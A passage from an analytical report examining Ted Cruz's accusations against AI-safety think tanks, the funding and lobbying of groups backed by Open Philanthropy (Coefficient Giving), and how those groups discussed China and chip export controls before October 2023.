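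Alternatively, the British government could be the principal and GovAI its agent. Most of the letter supports this reading, since Cruz was complaining about European governments that had "moved to regulate within the United States". GovAI was close to the British government, writing memos for officials, lending staff to the science department, and publishing research with the AI Safety Institute. But advising a government is different from taking its instructions. In a 1982 case about an Irish-American aid group, a federal appeals court read the word "request" in FARA broadly, but still looked for a principal that had asked particular people to follow a particular course.

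GovAI named Open Philanthropy, an American billionaire's foundation, as its largest funder to date, so its money did not come mainly from Britain either. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists $3.5 million in general support for 2024, equal to more than half of the $6.07 million GovAI spent that year. Some of GovAI's other donors were anonymous, so the published accounts don't rule out foreign money. Cruz did not mention Open Philanthropy anywhere in this letter, and its American funding would have weakened his complaint about foreign influence.

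The conference is the best evidence that GovAI acted with a foreign government in the United States. But according to GovAI, about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society discussed 51 papers there on the safety policies that AI companies had promised to write. Those are company policies, not government policy, although Cruz saw the event as preparation for global regulation. The comments to agencies and the Washington meetings were about government policy, but Cruz cited nothing to suggest that Britain had asked for them. He needed evidence of at least one activity that was both political and done at a foreign principal's request, such as an email from a British official asking GovAI to press NIST for a particular rule.

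Cruz said in a footnote that no FARA exemption applied to GovAI. The law exempts people engaged only in "scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits", but he cited Justice Department advice that any political activity forfeits this protection. He was probably right that GovAI could not rely on it, because GovAI's own reports list policy advice beside its research. But he did not discuss the other exemptions. One covers activities that do not predominantly serve a foreign interest, and another covers agents of non-governmental foreign organisations who have registered under the ordinary lobbying law. GovAI would need an exemption only if it was a foreign agent.

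GovAI's spokesperson told FedScoop that the centre was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities "if required" (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). A Reuters report in Business Day, *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*, carried the same statement. If GovAI was independent, the second condition was not met, but the spokesperson gave no details about its funding or its work for Britain.

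Cruz had asked the Justice Department to provide, by 12 December, any registration by GovAI and any correspondence with it. The department did not immediately comment to FedScoop, and no public action against GovAI is known. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024) suggested that the department might pay more attention to such groups in the coming year. But in February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, and GovAI's public comments and meetings did not fit that description.

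### Whom Cruz accused, and where China came in

| | Letter about RAND | Letter about GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accused | An American think tank | A nonprofit run mainly from Britain |
| Charge | Helping to write rules that would restrict speech and protect large AI companies | Influencing American policy without registering |
| Supposed beneficiary | Anthropic, OpenAI and the Biden administration | Not stated clearly; apparently the British government |
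| Open Philanthropy | Named as a funder | Not mentioned |
| China | Absent from the argument | In the closing argument |

RAND and GovAI were more closely connected than Cruz suggested in his letters. McCauley, whom he had named in September as a link between RAND and OpenAI, sat on GovAI's board with Helen Toner of CSET, the think tank that Matheny founded. Effective Ventures, an effective altruist charity, had also been GovAI's fiscal sponsor for years. Cruz could have used these ties to describe a single network, but he presented RAND as a servant of American companies and GovAI as an instrument of foreign regulators. The letters' common theme was censorship. Cruz wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it mentioned unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, though its annual reports are mostly about regulating advanced models and the computing power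 behind them.

Cruz did not mention China in his case against RAND, even though he had already connected it with AI regulation. In an opening statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published that summer, he warned that such regulation would put the United States behind in the race with China. He repeated the argument in the November letter, writing that adopting Europe's agenda would "set the U.S. behind China". The committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, made the same argument and added that the agenda would harm the Texas technology industry, a claim that is not in the letter.

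Cruz supported his account of China's plans with a Politico Magazine article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, which received funding from Open Philanthropy. GovAI had advised the Commerce Department on export controls. Cruz treated GovAI's comments to the government as evidence of foreign influence without mentioning that some of them were about export controls.

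Any pressure these letters put on the funded groups to talk about China began more than a year after Politico's first investigation, so the letters cannot explain what the groups said about China before that pressure began. Only the November letter gave the groups an obvious reason to talk about China, because it treated safety rules as helping China.

### What Cruz did as chairman

Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate. He could then hold hearings and had a realistic chance of obtaining subpoenas, but he does not appear to have used either against RAND or GovAI.

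Cruz pursued the censorship charge. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on officials who pressed technology companies to remove lawful speech, and Cruz released a report on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's role. According to MeriTalk, he also claimed that a NIST programme that tested AI products for hateful content was the start of a "censorship apparatus for AI".

Cruz did investigate a different AI nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, as described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. The Forum had received federal grants to promote the "equitable use of AI" and, like GovAI, had joined NIST's safety consortium. Public money gave a Senate committee a more straightforward reason to ask questions than a private foundation's grants did.

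Biden's order, the main subject of the letter to RAND, was also no longer in force by then. When the Washington Examiner wrote again about Cruz's letters to the agencies in April 2026, his office did not respond to its request for comment.

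## What the funders and their grantees changed afterwards

Well before Cruz wrote to RAND, groups worried about catastrophic risk had begun to lobby Congress openly. Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (February 2024) that the Center for AI Policy and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and that each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. He called this an escalation of a fight previously conducted mostly through think tanks and congressional fellowships.

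The foundation later changed its name, and Moskovitz gave up his personal stake in Anthropic. Some groups hired Republicans or courted conservatives. The groups attributed very few of these changes to the criticism.

### The move to registered lobbying

Registered lobbyists in Washington file public reports four times a year that list who is lobbying, their past government jobs, roughly how much the client spent and which subjects were raised. The reports don't list the client's donors or what a lobbyist asked of a particular office. Still, they make registered lobbying easier to trace than Jeff Alstott's licensing plan, which Bordelon had needed a private email to learn about.

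The Center for AI Safety's arm, the Action Fund, had a lobbying registration that took effect on 11 September 2023, so Bordelon's Politico investigation of 13 October can't explain why it took up lobbying. The Center for AI Policy had launched in June as a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may campaign for particular laws and candidates, so it probably meant to lobby regardless of what Politico printed.

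Open Philanthropy had supported the Center for AI Safety, but it is not known to have funded the Center for AI Policy, which later asked it for money without success. The policy group's backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. A third group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, received money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and had registered lobbyists by early 2024. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* lists the subject of the group's lobbying only as the "responsible governance" of AI and other new technologies. The Center for AI Policy was much blunter, mentioning "catastrophic risks" in nearly all its filings.

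The Center for AI Policy spent roughly half a million dollars on lobbying in all. Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying filings, puts the total at $483,720 up to March 2025, including $77,591 in the first quarter of that year. Another Legis1 summary lists $74,165 for the following quarter but gives a total of $531,720, although adding that quarter to the earlier total gives about $558,000. Either way, the group spent less per quarter in 2025 than at the end of 2023, so the escalation did not continue at this group.

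For comparison, OpenAI spent $1.13 million on lobbying in 2024 alone, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*. The new lobbying operation was small, even though Open Philanthropy's research grants were large. Critics had told Bordelon that the lobbying was a "well-funded smokescreen".

Its results are harder to judge. The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in May 2025 that it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, including one that would have given a safety office more power. None of the bills passed. He was appealing for donations at the time, so he had reason to stress the successes. He would not name the offices, because that would be "a serious breach of DC norms". The group prided itself on lobbying openly, but without those names the public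 could no more trace a clause to it than to Horizon's fellows.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

Green-Lowe's appeal failed. The group had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month, mostly to pay its staff of ten. Soon afterwards, Kraus announced in the group's newsletter (*AI Policy Weekly #77*) that the group was closing for lack of money, though new donations might still revive it.

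In 2024 several donors gave the group six-figure sums after half-hour video calls. The next year its funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders, including Open Philanthropy, that he had approached without success. Those who gave reasons said they had more promising options, that politics no longer looked like an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised them against funding the group.

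A reader who worked in government relations offered another explanation in a comment on his post. The reader wrote that someone had made an "effective effort" to tie safety groups to their funders, which had made supporting federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. The reader cited Politico as an example but did not know whether the coverage had affected any funder's decision. Another commenter treated this guess as fact and complained of donors "buckling under the pressure" of one or two hostile articles. A third suspected that funders with money in AI companies preferred groups that would not slow those companies down, but was also unsure.

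None of the reasons funders had given Green-Lowe involved the press. Donors could also have doubted the group itself. Its four founding volunteers had no political experience, and most of them left soon after it hired its first professionals. The group's closure is therefore weak evidence that the backlash frightened donors away from open advocacy, although people in the movement suggested this more directly here than in any other case.

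### Quiet expertise or an open campaign

The funding dispute was part of a larger argument within the movement. Open Philanthropy had mostly paid for research and for experts who could advise officials, and much of that advice was private. The reader who complained about nervous donors thought this approach was self-defeating. The reader wrote that safety advocates avoided saying what they meant in order to "get in the right rooms", and then nobody listened when they spoke up.

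Green-Lowe made the fullest case for campaigning. Many of the staffers he met had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, and good research would not help if it never reached them. Offices also wanted to know which part of the public he represented and what other groups thought of his proposals, questions that a researcher with no supporters outside Washington would struggle to answer. His group therefore brought students from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI's dangers and planned to recruit teachers and firefighters.

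He believed that the movement had already wasted one opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from Sam Altman and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio alarmed Congress but the movement had "neither a concrete policy to offer" nor a network to promote one. He was only partly right, because Alstott's licensing plan was already circulating in Congress that April. But Alstott had kept the plan out of public view, so the movement couldn't build public support for it.

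Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because it "very rarely repeals its own laws", whereas a new president can cancel the previous one's orders. One argument for caution is that a badly designed AI law would be just as hard to remove. Another is that a public campaign might turn AI safety into one party's cause, which would then make progress only when that party was in power.

One commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a later post in the same series, thought advocates could avoid this. The commenter wrote that Republican opposition came mostly from a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done, and that even in 2025 Republican staffers were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk but were waiting for the Trump administration's position. In the commenter's view, the mistake of 2022 to 2024 was endorsing bills that lacked sponsors from both parties.

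Whenever Green-Lowe's group raised a ban or pause on research into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, staffers gave it "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. He asked instead for mandatory private audits of the most advanced models, with a small government office that could block a release. He and the quieter groups disagreed about how much to ask for in public, but they all adjusted their requests to what officials would listen to.

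Neither approach has had much lasting effect on law. RAND's quiet advice may have shaped Biden's executive order, but Trump revoked the order within 15 months. The Center for AI Policy's known edits went into bills that did not pass.

### What the groups and their funder disclose

Green-Lowe linked one change in his group's conduct to hostile coverage. He wrote that the press had depicted safety advocacy as a "naive or corrupt pet project" of billionaires, so his staff tried to win the trust of important journalists by supplying facts and introductions, even for articles that would not quote them. He claimed that, as a result, coverage had shifted from the movement's donors to its proposals. That may have been true of some reporters, but the Washington Examiner was investigating Horizon's funding six months after he wrote.

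There is little sign that critics got the openness about money they had asked for. Horizon publishes its fellows' names and placements, but it already did so in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, refers readers to the list and reports that every fellow up to that point had found a host.

Horizon's income is still much harder to trace than its placements. Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave 39 percent of this. At least another 58 percent came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and two other intermediaries that pass on their clients' money. Judging by these filings, Open Philanthropy's share could be anywhere from about two fifths to nearly all of the total.

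CSET had less to disclose because it had named its main funder in a 2021 press release. The clearest change at RAND was that Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's explanation of his departure did not mention the press.

Open Philanthropy became less transparent. In its early years it published notes of nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, but its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that this kind of "radical transparency didn't scale well". Since it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, each of its programmes has had its own page of "featured grants" in place of one central database. If these pages list only a selection, a reporter who wanted to repeat Bordelon's work would have to find the remaining grants in tax filings or ask the recipients.

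The programmes have also become funds that other donors can join, and their pages list only the contributors who agree to be named. In 2023 a reader could assume that most of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. As more donors join, the public may not be able to identify some of the people paying for AI policy work.

### The new name and the Anthropic stake

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the change as part of a plan to help more funders "increase their impact". For most of its history it had worked mainly as staff for Good Ventures, and many people thought the two were the same. By 2025 it was also raising large sums from others, including more than $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning. Its communications director also said that people confused it with better-known organisations and that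 many of its own staff felt the old name no longer fitted.

The foundation did not list effective altruism or criticism from the press or Congress among its reasons. The sums from other donors support its explanation, and the date, two years after Politico's first story, is not evidence of a hidden motive.

Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. Bordelon's sources had complained about that appearance. The transfer also made his earlier promise to give away any returns much harder to break.

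The transfer did not remove every conflict of interest. A charity that owns part of Anthropic has more to give away if the company prospers, so whoever runs the charity still has some reason to care how Congress treats Anthropic. Selling the shares would have removed that reason. The transfer also did not affect Karnofsky's interest in the company through his wife.

The groups' distance from the effective altruist label varied. Horizon had dropped a reference to shared interests with its funder by October 2023, but the movement's own website still carried *2026 Horizon Fellowship* and filed it under "Global catastrophic risks". Anthropic was never a grantee, though critics often treated it as part of the same network. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela have distanced themselves from the movement, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away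 billions. Where will it go?*

### Republican lobbyists

From January 2025 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so any group that wanted a new law needed their votes. That April, the Center for AI Policy revised its model bill to make it "more Republican-friendly", as Green-Lowe put it, by shifting some work from a government agency to private auditors. He attributed the change to Republican preferences, not to bad press.

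Its staff included people who had worked for each party, and so did other lobbying teams.

| Client | Had worked for Republicans | Had worked for Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, own staff | Brian Waldrip (Rep. John Mica) | Kate Forscey (Rep. Anna Eshoo) |
| Center for AI Policy, outside lobbyists | Mark Williams (Reps. Michael Conaway, Todd Rokita and Sam Johnson) | Cristina Antelo (Senate Democratic Steering Committee) |
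| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Party not listed: Satya Thallam (White House budget office) | Douglass Calidas (Sens. Amy Klobuchar and Joe Manchin) |
| Client in a July 2026 filing on "uncontrolled superintelligence" | Former Reps. Chris Stewart and Drew Ferguson; Shaun Taylor (Rep. Pat Fallon) | Ethan Saxon (Sen. Richard Blumenthal); Carrie Adams (Sen. Chuck Schumer) |

The outside lobbyists in the second row are listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The center is apparently the same group under a longer name, although Legis1 describes the group's lobbying as entirely in-house. The last row is based on a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that shows no link to Open Philanthropy. The report is evidence that former Republican congressmen now lobby on the most extreme AI risks, but not that the funded groups hired them.

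The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, argued that safety groups hired "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while their staff, donors and aims remained overwhelmingly Democratic. The table is at least as consistent with normal practice, since Washington lobbying teams commonly include people from both parties. But the charge is about who decides what the lobbyists ask for, which filings can't show.

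The Bull Moose Project made the charge in *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report that also makes the network look far richer than it was. About $37.8 billion of the total is money that donors have pledged but not spent, so none of it could have paid for Republican lobbyists. Transformer arrived at the same figure by estimating what Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away if they kept their promises and the company went public at its current valuation.

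Outreach to conservatives extended beyond Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that two groups that promote state AI laws, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. The Secure AI Project told the Examiner that it was proud to support legislators of both parties and officials often approached it first. It does not publish its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient Giving is one of them. The Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that by July 2026 another safety group, Public First Action, was starting a $15 million campaign for Republican lawmakers.

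### Humans First

Humans First changed its politics more abruptly than any of these groups. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall for people on both the left and the right. Joe Allen, an associate of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, represented the right. One of the organisers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump.

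A month later Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that the joint effort had been a good idea in theory but left and right "operate in completely different ways".

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the conservative site Dossier, did not believe the conversion was real. He wrote there that nobody can change what an authentic movement believes, "but you can change the wrapper on a product". He also argued that the safety standards conservatives now supported would leave them with no meaningful say in how institutions wrote or enforced the rules.

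He had some reason to be suspicious. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Alstott had recommended something similar to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. But the signatories put their own names to the letter, and Kremer's reasons were different from Alstott's. She talked about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults kill themselves, and about technology billionaires who had banned Trump from their platforms. Conservatives had been angry with their companies long before Humans First existed.

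Kremer also said that Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years and that Humans First had separated from it before she arrived. Open Philanthropy's records support the first claim, since the last payment they list for the centre is the exit grant of October 2023. The Examiner's mention of "early funding" from Open Philanthropy may therefore refer to the centre and not to Humans First. Kremer said the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she was still raising funds. The Examiner did not report who paid for the relaunch, which would be better evidence of whether the group was conservative or only presented itself that way.

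## What these groups said about China before October 2023

The backlash can't have pushed a group into talking about competition with China if the group was already doing so. By the time Politico published its first investigation, on 13 October 2023, several of the funded groups had been writing about Chinese AI for four years, in some cases about how to hold it back.

### Three grades of China-competition language

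A researcher who lists China among America's rivals is making a much milder claim than one who wants America to build the most powerful AI before China does. The difference matters for any later comparison, so the language needs grading:

1. Grade one is naming China as a rival. In a press release for a February 2020 report, CSET wrote that "China, Russia, and other authoritarian powers seek to achieve strategic advantage through AI".
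2. Grade two is defending a safety measure because it keeps the United States ahead. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told a House committee in June 2023 that "the United States can make safety a differentiator for our AI industry".
3. Grade three is calling on the United States to reach the most powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China.

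Aschenbrenner's essay came after the backlash and did not come from a funded group. No funded group is known to have produced a clear example of grade three before October 2023.

Each grade describes a reason for supporting a policy, so the same policy can fall under different grades. Someone might want companies to test their models because accidents kill people, which is unrelated to China, or because an accident would make America lose its lead, which is grade two. Export controls on computer chips are harder to grade. Their direct purpose is to hold China back, so anyone who supports them already treats China as a rival, but a supporter may want to use the extra time for safety work rather than to develop AI faster.

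### CSET's purpose and its early work on chips

When it funded CSET in 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that the "single-minded pursuit" of technological superiority could greatly worsen the worst risks from AI, including pre-emptive first strikes. In Georgetown University's launch announcement, *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny talked about the benefits and risks of new technology and did not mention China.

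CSET was bound to write about China. It aimed in part to assess technology in the countries that interested American officials, and its founding team included William Hannas, who had been the CIA's main analyst of open sources on Chinese science, and Helen Toner, who had lived in Beijing while studying Chinese AI.

By the end of its first year, CSET was publishing on how to limit China's supply of AI chips. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Saif Khan identified the weak point as photolithography, the use of light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML made all of the most advanced machines, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon made the next best. Khan estimated that without these machines, and other equipment from the United States and Japan, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to 90-nanometre features at best. Leading AI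 chips had features of 16 nanometres or less, which made them faster and more efficient.

The three governments already required licences for such machines but often granted them. Khan described a stricter system that would refuse most applications. He also warned of lost sales, companies moving abroad to escape the rules, and possible Chinese retaliation. He thanked Toner and Jeff Alstott, among others, for their comments. Alstott later wrote the licensing plan at RAND.

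Colleagues made similar arguments. Ben Buchanan, a CSET fellow, testified on export controls to the Senate Banking Committee in July 2019 and cautioned that the legal tool and the technology both had to be a good fit (Buchanan 2019). Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, saw substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, but also called for a careful balance of interests. In *Agile Alliances* (2020), Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues proposed that America work with its allies on a "democratic way of AI". Their co-author Tarun Chhabra soon went to the White House.

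*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, January 2021) gave the fullest version of the chip policy. It recommended that America and its allies refuse China the equipment to make advanced chips but continue to sell it the chips themselves for peaceful commercial use. China would then stay dependent on imports, and the allies could use that dependence to keep chips from the Chinese military and from use in surveillance and nuclear weapons design. Khan also argued that control of chip production would let democracies ensure that AI was "developed and deployed safely and ethically".

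Matheny said in 2023 that safety would help America keep its lead. Khan argued the reverse, that America's lead would help make AI safe. Both men wanted America ahead, but only Khan's argument gives someone who cares only about catastrophic risk a reason to want that.

### From CSET to the White House

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Matheny served on it while running CSET. In 2021 the commission warned that America was unprepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also argued for working with allies, saying the United States could not counter "authoritarian rivals" alone.

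The commission was a government body, so its statements don't count as those of a funded group. But Matheny was one of its members, and its combination of more spending at home and tighter controls on China is closer to grade three than anything in Khan's papers.

Matheny went to the White House in March 2021 to lead policy on technology and national security. Chhabra joined the National Security Council, and Matheny brought in Buchanan from Georgetown. Khan also joined the council's staff, and by late 2023 he was testifying to Congress for the Commerce Department.

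WIRED traced the key work on the October 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats that finding. Transformer's main funder is the foundation that also funded CSET, so the outlet had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of the foundation's grantees. ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* also credits a "small team" in the White House with moving early on the controls. In a conversation published by The Cipher Brief (2024), Buchanan counted the controls among the administration's AI policies from before ChatGPT.

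The controls that the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022 were tougher than Khan had recommended. They restricted chipmaking equipment, as he wanted. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says they also stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best chips for AI. The ban covered every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses. The United States also acted alone at first, although Khan had wanted the allies to move together. CSET alumni may have changed their minds once in office, or other officials may have wanted tougher controls than they did. In either case, the text of the rules is evidence that the government did not simply adopt a CSET plan.

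Matheny left the White House in June 2022, four months before the rules appeared, so he could have shaped the preparation but not the final decisions. The policy began in Trump's first term and Biden intensified it, TIME reported. Both parties in Congress applauded Biden's move, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). A few people from CSET probably supplied much of the technical design for a policy that many in Washington already wanted. They supported chip controls years before anyone in Congress attacked their funding.

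### Chip controls as a safety measure

Slowing China's AI may look like an odd aim for people who fear an arms race. Those who support the controls for the sake of safety reason roughly as follows:

1. The most dangerous future models will need enormous numbers of advanced chips.
2. Only a few companies can make those chips, or the machines that produce them, so governments can limit who gets them.
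3. If China is well behind, American developers can afford to delay a model for testing without China overtaking them.
4. Because chips are physical objects, governments can count and track them, which is much harder to do with data or code.

If thorough testing of a new model takes three months, a developer one month ahead of its rival would lose its lead by testing, but a developer a year ahead would still be nine months ahead. The controls are meant to lengthen a developer's lead enough that it can test without losing it.

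Tracking would be useful even to someone who does not care which country leads, because any agreement to limit dangerous training would need a way to detect cheating. In his June 2023 testimony, Matheny asked for research into controls built into chips to prevent anyone from developing large models without safeguards. He also wanted companies to report very large computing clusters and training runs, and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example, a figure that later appeared in Biden's executive order.

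The argument's third step is the weakest, because a company with a year's lead doesn't have to use any of that time for testing. American companies also race one another, so OpenAI could be far ahead of every Chinese developer and still hurry because of Google. Export controls can create time for safety work, but companies would use it that way only if regulation required it or they chose to hold back.

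A deeper objection is that the export controls intensify the race. They showed China's leaders that Washington considered AI decisive for national power, which gave them a reason to invest more in it. They also reduced American influence somewhat, since a country that no longer buys American chips has less to lose by ignoring American wishes on safety. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, makes the case most fully. It argues that the controls blocked international cooperation on safety, and that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, where the best chips are made. It also cites a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

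Some of this has happened. China responded to the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, in what The Wire China called "a cycle of tit-for-tat retaliation". But the claim about cooperation is too strong. The controls may have made cooperation harder, but China still attended Britain's AI safety summit a year after they began, and the essay itself describes China presenting a new network of safety institutes in Paris in 2025.

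Supporters reply that China had already decided to make its own chips. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* says China adopted a plan to replace foreign chips, with more than $100 billion in subsidies, two years before Trump first took office. Chhabra gave a later date in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said "the shot was fired" when the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, and he said it was unwise for Beijing to rely on America after that.

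This reply answers the charge that the 2022 controls started China's drive for self-sufficiency, but not the charge that they sped it up. It also casts doubt on Khan's original plan to preserve China's dependence and use it as leverage. If Beijing had decided by 2019 that dependence was intolerable, the leverage was always going to be temporary. Whether the controls reduced the danger overall depends on how long they delay China and what American companies do in the meantime, neither of which is settled.

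Effective altruists had no single view of China, and they were arguing about the US chip export controls within days of their announcement in October 2022. On the movement's online forum, one writer asked whether separating the American and Chinese economies would make war more likely and hamper cooperation on pandemics and climate change. A commenter guessed that the controls would set Chinese AI back a few years, but regretted losing chips as a means of pressing China on safety standards. Another thought the controls would persuade China that it was in an arms race.

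### The criticism from the left

Five months before Politico's investigation, the socialist magazine Jacobin attacked the same network for being too hostile to China. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis argued that longtermists, who prioritize humanity's distant future, had been "key players" in Biden's decision to impose the chip controls.

Davis's evidence was mostly public. Matheny had urged Congress in September 2020 to control chipmaking equipment, and had then held a White House post whose duties included advising on such controls. Khan had published repeatedly on the subject before joining the National Security Council. Davis also noticed that the rules mentioned China's use of supercomputers for weapons and surveillance, concerns that CSET's papers had also raised. That parallel is weak evidence, because Pentagon officials had worried about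 Chinese weapons long before CSET existed. The careers and testimony are much stronger support for his claim that these people mattered.

Davis went further in February 2024, after the Politico stories, writing in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. But the people he described were government officials by 2022, so to support this claim he needed some sign that CSET was instructing its former staff. Khan's recommendations also differed from the final rules, which makes direction from CSET less likely.

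The first article got a mixed reaction on the effective altruists' forum. One reader rejected much of it, pointing out that Davis blamed the controls for both a shortage and a glut of chips, but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor and found the rise in tension "fairly concerning". Others argued over whether Schmidt, whom Davis had included, was a longtermist.

In a later discussion, a commenter defended CSET as "very anti-escalatory". The commenter said its researchers, worried that false fears could start an arms race, had shown that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed. The commenter conceded that some of the same people's support for export controls was harder to classify. Another participant said Toner had written a good deal to dispel hawkish views, but also reported having met many hawks among people worried about AI catastrophe.

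Toner's work supports the defence. In June 2023 she and two co-authors argued in Foreign Affairs that Americans overrated China's AI, and that regulating AI at home would not cost the United States its lead. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, made the same case to Congress that month, at the hearing where Matheny spoke. He called China a "peer innovator" that was "not 10 feet tall" and told members, "We should not let the fear of China surpassing us deter our oversight" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, hearing transcript, 2024).

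CSET's researchers argued against exaggerated fears of China but also supported some measures to slow it down. Khan thanked Toner for her help with a paper on keeping China behind. The defence and the criticism are therefore each about half right.

The timing of Davis's first article also matters. Before October 2023, the sharpest public criticism of the funded groups' position on China was that it was too hawkish. A think tank trying to please those critics would have talked less about competition with China.

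### Where each group stood

RAND is the clearest case of grade two before the backlash. Matheny told the committee in June 2023 that a serious AI accident "could dissolve our lead", just as nuclear accidents had turned Americans against nuclear power. He said government safety standards had helped American aircraft and medicines win trust and lead their markets, and could do the same for AI.

Matheny was speaking to a committee whose chairman, Frank Lucas, had just said that America must remain the leader in AI. Witnesses outside the funded groups made the same kind of argument. Rumman Chowdhury, then at Harvard and later a critic of hidden ideology in AI measurement, told the members that "the real competitive advantage is trustworthiness". We can therefore infer little about effective altruism from Matheny's wording, but he was using this argument as RAND's chief executive four months before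 Politico wrote about RAND.

Two other groups had written about China. In *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019), Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, two of them from GovAI, discussed how America might keep its technological advantage as China rose. Six days before Politico's investigation, the Center for a New American Security criticised the chip controls as "too blunt an instrument" and feared they would weaken the American chip companies through which Washington might one day govern AI (CNAS, 2023).

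| Group | Evidence from before 13 October 2023 | Highest grade found |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Matheny's testimony, June 2023 | Two |
| CSET | *Agile Alliances*, 2020; Khan's papers on chips, 2019 and 2021 | One, with support for slowing China |
| GovAI | Leung and colleagues on export controls, 2019 | One |
| Center for a New American Security | Commentary on the chip controls, October 2023 | One |
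| Center for AI Safety | Statement on extinction, May 2023, with no mention of China | None known |
| Horizon | Placed fellows; not known to argue for policies of its own | None known |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Too new to have much of a public record | None known |

Only Horizon, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety could have first started talking about rivalry with China because of the backlash. The Center for AI Safety is the best test of the three, because Horizon leaves policy arguments to its fellows' hosts and Americans for Responsible Innovation has almost no record from before the backlash. The Center for AI Safety had made its best-known argument, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", without appealing to national rivalry.

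The other four could still have taken their arguments about China further after October 2023, or repeated them more often. CSET, GovAI or the Center for a New American Security might have moved from calling China a rival to defending safety rules as a way to beat it, and RAND might have gone on to call for reaching the most powerful AI first. One quotation can prove that a group had used an argument before October 2023, but detecting an increase would require counting its publications and testimony from before and after that date.

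## What these groups said about China after October 2023

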